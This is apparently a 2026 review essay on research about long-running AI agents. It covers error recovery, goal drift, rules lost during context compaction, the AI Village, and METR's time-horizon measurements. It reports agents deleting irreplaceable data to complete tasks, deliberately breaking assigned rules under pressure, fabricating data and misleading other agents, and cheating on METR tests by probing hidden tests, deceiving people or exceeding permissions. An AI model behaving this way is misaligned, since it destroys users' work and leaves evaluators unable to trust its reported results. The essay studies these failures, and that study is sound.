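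Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between software and terminal work to feedback. In software projects, a failing test reveals an error even if the agent missed it in its reasoning, and a passing test confirms the repair. Terminal tasks often lack such checks. Agents noticed their mistakes more often on these tasks than in software projects but could not repair them. In both kinds of work, agents that noticed a mistake solved the task at almost the same rate as those that did not.

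The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is not controlled because the terminal tasks were also harder. Agents solved well under half of them, compared with about three quarters of the software tasks. Most of the runs were terminal runs, which partly explains why the overall recovery rate was only 30.5%. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery and on noticing mistakes "directional".

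They also found harm in runs that passed. In one, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to make room, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved. Between 3 and 14 solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which language model judged the runs. A recovery rate based on the final result counts such runs as successes.

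### Choosing among finished runs

As a remedy, Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to read a trajectory and label each step. Most steps are correct, so a model could do fairly well by approving all of them. To prevent this, they rewarded Scout's judgments of the steps in a failed run by multiplying the share of correct steps it approved by the share of wrong steps it caught. Approving every step therefore earned nothing for judging the steps, whereas averaging the two shares would have given 0.5.

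They then let Scout choose the best of several runs of each task, using existing runs for the software and terminal tasks and new ones for biology. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, with five attempts per task, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2%, a gain of seven or eight tasks out of 89. On SWE-bench Verified, with about three attempts per task, it rose from 75.6% to 78.0%. On the biology tasks it rose from 50.1% to 53.2%, although Scout had not trained on any of them. Google's much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing from the same runs, reached 84.3% on Terminal-Bench and 75.8% on SWE-bench.

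Scout discards the runs that went wrong rather than helping an agent recover. This works for code in a test environment but not for a shop, where an agent can't make five payments to a supplier and then discard four of them. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a model like Scout could instead interrupt a run as soon as it detects a mistake, but their results don't measure how well that would work.

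### Longer tasks and broken tools

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark that makes tasks longer to see where agents fail. In operating-system and database tasks, it adds steps that no agent can skip, such as a permission check. In web and simulated-robot tasks, it joins several separate tasks into one.

The agents ran on GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Their success declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came after very few additions in web tasks and later in operating-system and database tasks. In the robot tasks, success fell steeply almost from the start.

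Some decline is unavoidable when tasks are joined. If an agent completes each of five independent tasks 80% of the time, it completes all five 33% of the time. A longer task exposes a new weakness only if the agent succeeds less often than this calculation predicts. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem, but their evidence for that is weak because it comes from two models from the same year.

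*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 327 retail tasks whose shortest solutions take five to nine tool calls. The agent cannot see all 1,665 tools, so it has to search for them, and it often needs one tool's result before it can use the next. Accuracy generally fell as the shortest solution got longer.

Newer models did much better, though size mattered too. Llama 3.3, from 2024, solved 19% of the tasks. Among the 2026 models, GPT-5.4 solved 52%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77%, but the small GPT-5.4 Mini solved only 3%.

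Liu and colleagues then broke some of the tools but always left at least one route to the answer. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to around 30% when only one route was left, and to 11% when that route was the longest one.

Tools did the most damage when they failed silently, returning a false value with no error message. For example, a tool that should return the status of a refund might return "tuna". After such a failure, GPT-5.4 used the false value in a later tool call 56% of the time, and Llama 3.3 did so 76% of the time. When a tool returned an error message instead, neither model ever used the message as a value in a later call. This fits the explanation that agents recover better when the environment signals an error.

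Most failed runs started well. In 72% of GPT-5.4's failures, the agent made some progress, took a step that led nowhere and never made progress again. Across the four models that Liu and colleagues analyzed in detail, the agent had already found a tool that would have helped before 78% of the useless calls in failed runs, but it tended to pick one it had found more recently. Forgetting or poor searching was not the main reason for the failures.

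Giving agents more time had little effect. When an agent was about to stop with a wrong answer, Liu and colleagues told it to continue exploring, up to five times per task. Most models gained less than five percentage points, even though the message was a hint that the answer was wrong.

### Does looking ahead help?

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that ordinary step-by-step reasoning judges each action only by how good it looks now. An agent that reasons this way can choose actions that cause problems later. For example, it might choose the cheapest supplier, which then changes its terms after the first order.

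An agent that chooses actions by short-sighted scores can provably do arbitrarily badly. If it scores action A above action B, there is always a possible world in which A leads to nothing and B leads to a reward of any chosen size. Keeping several candidate plans doesn't help if the agent ranks them by the same scores. In some of these worlds, looking one step ahead is enough to find the best plan. The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often real tasks have this structure.

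To measure this, the researchers had agents answer questions by following links in a database of facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. They compared four ways of choosing the next link. Their own method, FLARE, simulates several possible continuations, has a language model score the outcomes, and takes only the first step of the best one before planning again.

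| Method | Fell into a trap at the first step | Average step of the first error | Recovered after the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-looking next step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Several paths, ranked by the same scores | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

Looking ahead delayed the first error and made recovery more than five times as likely. The first decision mattered most. The differences between methods disappeared when the researchers forced every method to start correctly, and all of the methods failed when they forced a bad start.

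The models were old, however, ranging from Llama 3.1 to GPT-4o, and newer models may already do some of this planning in their reasoning. The same paper has evidence for this from ALFWorld, where a model trained with reinforcement learning to think succeeded in 77.4% of tasks without any explicit search, compared with 77.8% for an agent with FLARE and 61.3% for the plain step-by-step agent.

FLARE also needs to simulate the results of its actions. Simulation is easy in a database with fixed links, but a shop agent would have to predict how customers and suppliers will react. LeCun's proposal for a learned world model addresses the same problem.

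### Comparing recovery rates

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026), a smaller study, measured recovery more strictly. It used GPT-5.6 Terra to judge runs by Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, on two benchmarks for agents that use tools. By those judgments, the agent later corrected 18.7% of its wrong steps, and it corrected every error in 14.2% of the runs that had any. On τ²-bench, where agents serve customers, that share was only 3.4%.

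Li and Cai required the agent to correct every error, whereas Rahman and colleagues asked only whether it solved the task in the end, so their results don't show that Qwen3-8B is half as good at recovering as the agents in Rahman and colleagues' study. PlanBench-XL classifies 3.0% of failures as "weak recovery", but this is not a recovery rate because it leaves out every agent that recovered and went on to succeed.

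None of these studies measures recovery across successive generations of one model series on the same tasks, and Rahman and colleagues do not break their rates down by model. The best evidence of improvement is therefore indirect. Sinha and colleagues show that models trained to reason no longer copy their earlier errors in a simple task, and newer models solve more of PlanBench-XL.

### Language models as judges of failure

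Much of this evidence depends on language models that read trajectories and label what went wrong. Rahman and colleagues tested how well six leading models could find the first mistake in runs that people had already labeled. The best found the exact step in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. Counting answers within three steps as correct raised the best scores to about 50%.

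The models also had different biases. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed software runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged as failures were correct. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged less than a third as many correct runs but missed about two thirds of the failures. A study could therefore report a higher or lower error rate just because it used a different judge.

Two models agreed more closely when sorting mistakes into ten families (kappa 0.66) than when choosing the exact type of mistake (kappa 0.30), so Rahman and colleagues draw no conclusions from the narrow types. Their figures on how errors follow one another do not depend on a model's judgment of the type, so they avoid this problem.

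HORIZON's breakdown of failures is less certain. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.84 between their model judge and a human annotator, but this comes from only 40 trajectories and one person. Two people labeling 40 trajectories had a lower kappa of 0.61, so the judge may have matched one annotator's way of applying the categories. Li and Cai had their judge label everything three times and averaged the results, which reduces random variation but not consistent bias.

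The simpler tasks avoid these problems. A program can check a running total, and Liu and colleagues could use the known solutions to compute whether a tool call had made progress. But these tasks, such as adding up numbers attached to five-letter words, are less like real work.

### Looping in newer models

Looping was the typical failure of 2023. METR found much less of it in o1 than in GPT-4, but repeated actions were still among the most common faulty actions in the 2025 models that Rahman and colleagues studied. PlanBench-XL, which includes models from 2026, suggests that looping now depends heavily on the model.

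In 91% of its failed runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching for tools until the run ended. Across all its failed runs, it searched about 29 times for every tool it used. The searches may have differed in wording, but they led to almost no progress, so this is looping in the broader sense of repeating equivalent actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved far more tasks in a third as many turns, so a newer model does not necessarily loop less, at least when it is smaller and cheaper.

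GPT-5.4 had the opposite weakness and gave up in 77% of its failures, even though it was told that every task had a solution. GPT-4 also gave up too easily on WebArena in 2023, but there it was told that it could declare tasks impossible. DeepSeek-V4-Flash most often finished with a wrong answer, which is harder for a user to notice than giving up because it can look like success.

Agents can also keep each other running. Wang and colleagues describe a case from OpenClaw, an agent system in real use, in which two agents exchanged messages indefinitely because neither had a rule for stopping. Claudius and Seymour Cash, two agents in Anthropic's shop, did much the same at night.

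Andon Labs reports steady tool use in Vending-Bench 2, which indirectly suggests that the best models released later in 2026 stall less. But an agent can stay busy and still achieve far less than people do, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in MerchantBench.

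## 2025 and 2026: how goals, rules and past decisions get lost in long runs

Agents also fail by ceasing to follow instructions that they followed earlier in the same run. Suppose a shopkeeper tells an agent to spend no more than $200 on any order, and three months later the agent orders $350 worth of cola. There are at least three possible causes:

- The limit has left the context window. The scaffold sends the model only the most recent text, which no longer includes the shopkeeper's message.
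- The limit is still in the window but has little influence. It is one line at the top, followed by dozens of emails from customers who want more cola and a supplier's offer of a bulk discount.
- A summary has left the limit out. At the last compaction, the model wrote that the fridge needs cola by Thursday and did not mention the $200.

The shopkeeper sees the same order each time, but the causes need different remedies. A larger context window can keep the limit in context for longer and postpone compaction, but it doesn't help if the model is already failing to follow a limit that is there. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes goals that are missing from later contexts from goals that are present but no longer connected to what they refer to. It argues that the usual drift scores don't show which problem has occurred.

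### Goal drift under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether an agent keeps to a goal under pressure to abandon it. The agent managed a simulated investment fund. Its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input, told it either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The two goals required different stocks. The agent then received news articles and emails favoring the other goal, such as claims that pension funds needed higher returns. None directly told the agent to change its goal.

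The drift score compares the share of the available budget that the agent put into the right stocks with and without this pressure:

drift = share without pressure − share under pressure

An agent that invests 80% of its budget correctly in a calm run and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. The maximum is 1, and negative results count as 0.

The agents ran on four models from 2024, and each run lasted 30 steps, one per trading quarter. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimize emissions. With profit as the goal, the stronger models drifted more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Drift nearly disappeared when the instructions included a few more sentences calling the goal the agent's "one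 and only goal".

The agents had more trouble switching goals. In a second test, the agent had to pursue profit for up to 64 steps, then notice that it had met a set condition and switch to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even when the first phase filled more than 90,000 tokens. Both models used the same scaffold, so the difference came from the models themselves.

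All the models were worse at selling their old stocks than at buying the right new ones. In runs without added pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost none of the wrong stocks after the switch, but it kept more of its old stocks the longer the first phase had lasted.

Arike and colleagues tested whether distance from the original instruction caused the drift by replacing the first phase with a meaningless message of the same length. Drift was much lower in nearly every case. When they instead replaced the agent's past replies with random sentences, drift rose with the number of such replies. They conclude that agents mainly copy the pattern of their earlier behavior, though most of the correlations supporting this conclusion were not statistically significant. The conclusion fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that a model makes more mistakes when its history already contains some.

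### Newer models resist the pressure but can inherit drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and a more explicit prompt. They scored the state of the portfolio at each step, so an agent that drifted could return to a score of zero. If the agent has invested all its money, the score is the share of that money in the wrong stocks.

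GPT-4o mini still drifted under pressure, but all the newer models showed no drift or almost none over 30 steps. Every model had the same prompt and tools, so the improvement came from the models.

However, many of the newer models did worse when they took over a run that GPT-4o mini had begun. In one test, they took over after GPT-4o mini had drifted under pressure. In two others, they took over after it had pursued a temporary goal for 16 or 32 steps and then had 10 steps to switch back. The table shows which models consistently returned to zero drift within 10 steps of taking over.

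| Model | No drift in its own run under pressure | Recovers after taking over a drifting run | Recovers after a 16-step temporary goal | Recovers after a 32-step temporary goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| GPT-5 mini | yes | yes | no | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | yes | no | yes | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | yes | no | no | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with or without reasoning | yes | no | no | no |
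| Qwen3-235B | yes | no | no | no |

After the 32-step phase, most of the models recognized the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the old stocks. The prompt told them to use the whole budget, so Menon and colleagues count this as drift. A company that upgrades its agent's model mid-run could face the same problem, because the new model would inherit the old one's history. The first takeover test used only one GPT-4o mini run as its starting point, so it can't show how common the problem is.

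Some models also missed a change in their instructions. After 15 steps, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched. A shopkeeper who changes a standing rule may therefore need to announce the change in a new message as well as edit the original instructions.

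Inherited drift was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones but faced pressure to treat the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over a run under pressure. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio. The scores in both settings measure obedience to the assigned goal, so an agent that drifted towards treating the sickest patients first would score badly.

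### Rules that agents can see but stop following

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) found similar drift in more realistic software work. An agent completed 12 programming tasks in random order, with one rule in its system prompt. In some runs, the code included comments with arguments against the rule, ranging from a colleague's casual tip to a warning from the legal department.

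In one experiment, the rule told the agent to save time by reusing a stored login instead of rechecking it before sensitive operations. Under pressure, GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but was breaking it in all ten runs by the ninth task. A second model that read the runs found that GPT-5 mini was explicitly planning the violations, so it had not forgotten the rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke this rule.

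GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 mostly broke rules that conflicted with security or privacy, and kept rules that protected either one. Their training had probably given them values that the comments could appeal to. Grok Code Fast 1 instead gave up a privacy rule to keep more data. All three models used the same scaffold. Longer runs also had more hostile comments, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase came from length alone.

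Agents also overlook evidence about the task itself. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The agents may not have seen the evidence in some cases. But in many of these failures the necessary information was already somewhere in the system, so storing more of it would not have been enough. The percentages are rough because a single language model assigned the labels.

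### Rules that a summary drops

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested what happens to a rule during compaction. Each run began with a rule, such as a ban on purchases above $100. The agent then did some harmless work, the scaffold compacted the history, and a user asked for something the rule forbade. A program checked whether the agent's next tool call broke the rule. Seven models attempted each of nine such tasks three times under each condition.

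No model broke a rule when it could see the full history. After one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of runs. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5, 41% for GPT-5.4 mini, 30% for Qwen3.6-27B, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for GLM-5.1. Violations of the spending limit rose from zero to 43%.

Compaction increased violations most for rules that a model could not have guessed. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as the spending limit or a ban on emails to outsiders, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models often refuse to break those norms even when nobody has stated them. A safety test that covers only such norms would therefore miss most of compaction's effect.

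Chen confirmed that the missing rule caused the violations. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule when it had a full history of 5,900 tokens. When Chen gave it a summary without the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time. The rate returned to zero when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

Chen also had models work from each other's summaries. The table shows how often the agent broke a company rule, with 15 runs for each combination.

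| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as agent | GLM-5.1 as agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM-5.1 looked safe in the main test because it wrote good summaries. After a DeepSeek summary, violation rates ranged from 33% to 93% depending on the agent, so Chen overstates the result in concluding that only the summarizer matters.

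The scaffold also matters, because it sets the summary's length and the instructions for what to keep. When Chen shortened the summaries from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. With the summarizer from LangMem, a widely available software package, even GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 70% of runs. Long runs also go through compaction many times. If each compaction independently kept a rule 88% of the time, the rule would survive five in a row only 53% of the time. When Chen tested repeated compaction, the violation rate reached 78% after four rounds.

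Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, changes only the scaffold, which stores the rules separately and reinserts them word for word after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in all seven models. The agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions, so the remedy didn't make them too cautious. Keeping the oldest message, which contained the rule, out of the summary also worked, as did putting the rule in a system prompt that the scaffold never shortens.

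Pinning only works for rules that someone can write down as a sentence, so a preference an agent picked up from three months of a shopkeeper's comments would be hard to pin. Fake operator messages also persuaded agents to break a pinned rule in 17% of runs, or 10% when the scaffold labeled the rule as one that messages could not override. A $200 spending limit would be safer if the ordering tool rejected anything above it, since this doesn't depend on the model remembering or obeying it.

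### Longer windows and external memory

Agents obeyed perfectly with Chen's full histories, but those histories were short, and agents may obey less reliably with longer ones. Chen cites a 2026 study by Gamage in which agents followed prohibitions less reliably as a conversation got longer, even without compaction. In Menon and colleagues' experiments, most models also drifted more after 32 steps than after 16. A larger context window prevents some losses by delaying compaction, but it also gives the agent more text that can outweigh a rule. A possible early sign of this came in 2025, when GPT-4o mini did worse on Vending-Bench with a larger memory.

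In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers and found that researchers often confuse three properties: how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can read at once, and whether information survives from one session to the next. A model that can read a great deal of text at once can still start every session without any information from earlier ones. They report that the scaffold limits the length of tasks an agent can complete more often than the model does, but they list measuring the separate contributions of the two as an unsolved problem.

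In the Pokémon runs, Claude's notes helped it keep to its plans, but some developers also gave models tools made for the game. These tools helped the models navigate and described the state of the game, so the models didn't have to rely on their poor vision. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that models do dramatically better with such tools, but that it is then hard to tell how much of the problem a programmer has solved for them. A later model's progress in the game is good evidence that the model is better only if the scaffold has stayed the same.

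### More than a year in the AI Village

The AI Village, which Binksmith helps run for the charity AI Digest, uses nearly the same general-purpose scaffold for all its agents. Since April 2025, agents from competing companies have worked there every weekday on open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity or organizing an event. Each has its own computer, and they share a group chat. The Village began with four agents working two hours a day and has grown to 27 working eight hours a day, according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

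The scaffold repeats the current goal in every agent's system prompt, so an agent can't lose it through compaction. Agents can more easily forget their own past. After every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to write down what it wants to remember, and the agent then starts a new session with only its notes and recent events. When the notes get too long, the agent has to shorten them. It can ask another model to search the full history, but only if it realizes that something is missing. Binksmith says that an agent sometimes forgets it has a Twitter account and never tweets again.

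Agents could lose track of past decisions while still pursuing their goal. In September 2025, the agents designed an experiment on how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it. After two weeks, they had recruited 39 of the 126 participants they needed. They then discovered that they had never built the different conditions they had planned to compare. This account comes from AI Digest's timeline, whose entries are written by a language model.

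Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that agents became much better at sticking to their goals during the year. OpenAI's o3 regularly abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets. It also invented placeholder data and later forgot that the data was fake. It once convinced the other agents that a nonexistent list of 93 contacts was real, and they lost more than eight hours as a result. By the end of the year, GPT-5.2 had shown none of these habits. In a chess tournament, Claude Opus 4.5 worked at almost twice the pace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completing 15 games to Sonnet's 8.

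Most of this improvement probably came from the models. The operators ran a second copy of Opus 4.5 in a scaffold based on Claude Code, and over four months they noticed no major difference between the two copies. But the Village is not a controlled experiment, because it usually has only one copy of each model, with its own accumulated notes, and in the early months human viewers could help or distract the agents through the chat.

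Other problems persisted or took new forms. At the end of 2025, agents still became less effective once they had done the most obvious parts of a job. GPT-4.1 had often looped in 2025. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that by May 2026 GPT-5.4 no longer did this, but repeatedly searched the Village's history to no purpose. The 2026 agents raised $510 for charity, compared with about $2,000 the year before. Tekofsky attributes this mainly to a smaller human audience, so the totals are weak evidence of the agents' abilities.

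Rewriting notes could also distort a sensible decision. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that agents on a social network for AIs were repeating themselves, so it wrote down which threads to avoid. When the scaffold later required it to shorten its notes, it turned this into a long list of forbidden threads, which it said it had to avoid to prevent "context collapse within the simulation".

When something blocked its work, Gemini 2.5 Pro posted hundreds of nearly identical messages saying it would wait. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* quotes one of them: "The only way out is to act, not talk. I will wait." By June 2026, it had spent weeks convinced that an adversary was sabotaging its computer.

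On June 22, the operators asked the other agents to help. The agents took nine minutes to talk Gemini 2.5 Pro out of the belief, according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*. The correction was in its notes by the end of the day and was still there a week later. Gemini 2.5 Pro resumed work on its assigned goals but was no better at them than before. It now attributed its problems to software bugs, though most came from clicking in the wrong places.

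## 2026: task horizons pass a working week and become hard to measure

The AI Village shows how agents changed during 2025 but doesn't measure the change. The best-known measure in 2026 was still METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that an agent completes at a given success rate. By the spring, the best agents could do so many of METR's longest tasks that METR could no longer determine the limit of their abilities.

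### More long tasks

In January, METR replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mainly to fix confusing instructions, scoring errors and loopholes that let agents cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

The new suite changed the scores of existing models. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320, while the estimate for a GPT-4 model from November 2023 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR had also switched to different testing software. It considers the effect small, although on the old tasks the switch lowered o3's horizon from 94 to 78 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164.

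Because older models moved down and newer ones moved up, progress looked faster. The last column of the table follows from the doubling times.

| Models included | Suite | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | old | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | old | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | new | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | old | 109 days | 10 times |
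| Since 2024 | new | 89 days | 17 times |

METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them. It prefers the new suite, and the new doubling time since 2023 lies within the old one's margin of error. But extending one of these trends by a year could give anything from a fourfold to a seventeenfold increase in task horizons.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the top of the scale

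METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on February 20, with a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour. On March 3, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. After the correction, the 50% estimate was about 12 hours.

This was far ahead of expectations. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March she already thought this much too conservative. But she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end was about 12 times the lower end, compared with four times for Opus 4.5.

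Understanding AI explains that METR needs both tasks an agent fails and tasks it completes, and that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

At the top of the scale, results on a few tasks can greatly change an agent's estimated horizon. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite are ten tasks of 16 hours each, and an agent solves six of them. With the average slope of METR's success curves, its 50% horizon would be about 26 hours. If it solved eight, the horizon would be about 79 hours. Solving two more tasks would triple the estimate, and both estimates would be longer than any task the agent had attempted.

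The choice of curve matters too, especially for the 80% horizon. The table combines the first estimate for Opus 4.6 with two models from METR's old suite.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (before the correction) | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 7% |

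From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about 15-fold, but the 80% horizon grew only about fourfold. Agents appear to have learned to do much longer tasks without becoming much more reliable at shorter ones.

However, much of this gap may come from the choice of curve. In March, METR (2026) published a study by Alexander Barry of how such modeling choices affect the results. The logistic curve is very sensitive to success on very easy tasks, which tends to make it too flat. This lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. For recent models, other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Applying both maximum changes to the first figures for Opus 4.6 would give a 50% horizon of about 9.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 2.1 hours. The 80% horizon would then be 22% of the 50% horizon, close to the ratio for earlier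 models.

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. In June, METR (2026) tested the next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish a limit. The model still misread subtle instructions in some difficult tasks. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

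### One model, three estimates

The tasks were also becoming harder to score. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same basic scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

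METR runs each task six times. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model cheated, but for GPT-5.6 Sol it also calculated the horizon in two other ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
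| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The estimates differ so much because the suite has few tasks at the top of the scale. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. Under METR's confidentiality agreement, OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

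For a user, 11.3 hours is the most useful of the three figures, because an agent that passes the tests without doing the work has produced nothing of value and made the failure harder to notice. As a measure of ability, it could be too low, because GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut, or too high if the reviewers missed some cheating.

GPT-5.4 had the same problem before GPT-5.6 Sol. According to gentic.news, GPT-5.4's horizon was about 5.7 hours under METR's standard scoring and longer when its successful manipulations counted. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, found that agents from several companies had cheated in some apparently successful runs of long tasks. On hard tasks, agents "routinely" deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete the task or appear to.

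The amount of cheating can also depend on the wording of the prompt and the task. A horizon measured this way partly reflects how well METR closed the loopholes in its tests, and a company that gives agents long tasks has to close the loopholes in its own checks.

### The update of November 2026

On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tests public models on skills that could speed up AI research. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

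*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold in a year. This almost exactly matches the rate on METR's old suite for models since 2024, so growth on these tasks does not seem to have slowed.

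Cotra had given task horizons only a 20% chance of exceeding 40 hours, about a working week, by the end of 2026. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow from 40 hours to a working month of 167 hours in about seven and a half months, reaching it around the middle of 2027. That is at least a year before the range Kwa and colleagues projected in 2025 from the seven-month doubling trend.

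The length of the longest tasks is uncertain, since timing even one person on such a task takes a week. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how much errors in the human times could affect the horizons. METR treats the average time of successful attempts as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in these times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that people often fail. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

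The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon shifts by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. The estimated growth rate is less reliable if the error depends on task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned better contractors to harder tasks. If it did, their faster work would make the long tasks look shorter than they are, and the estimated growth in horizons would be too slow.

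Tasks that a program can check may also be a special case. METR's *Progress Report* says agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress is cheap to verify. In MirrorCode, a benchmark METR developed with Epoch AI, an agent gets a working copy of a complex program and has to recreate it in another programming language without seeing the original code. The agent can succeed at tasks that would take people weeks, but few jobs come with a working copy of the finished product.

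### Tasks that need judgment

For the November update, METR included tasks in which the agent gets no quick signal of success. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models did worse than people at scoring the arguments.

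Newer models made some progress on designing evaluations. METR rated models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on work requiring judgment. A borderline rating evidently did not mean that a METR researcher would want to use the result.

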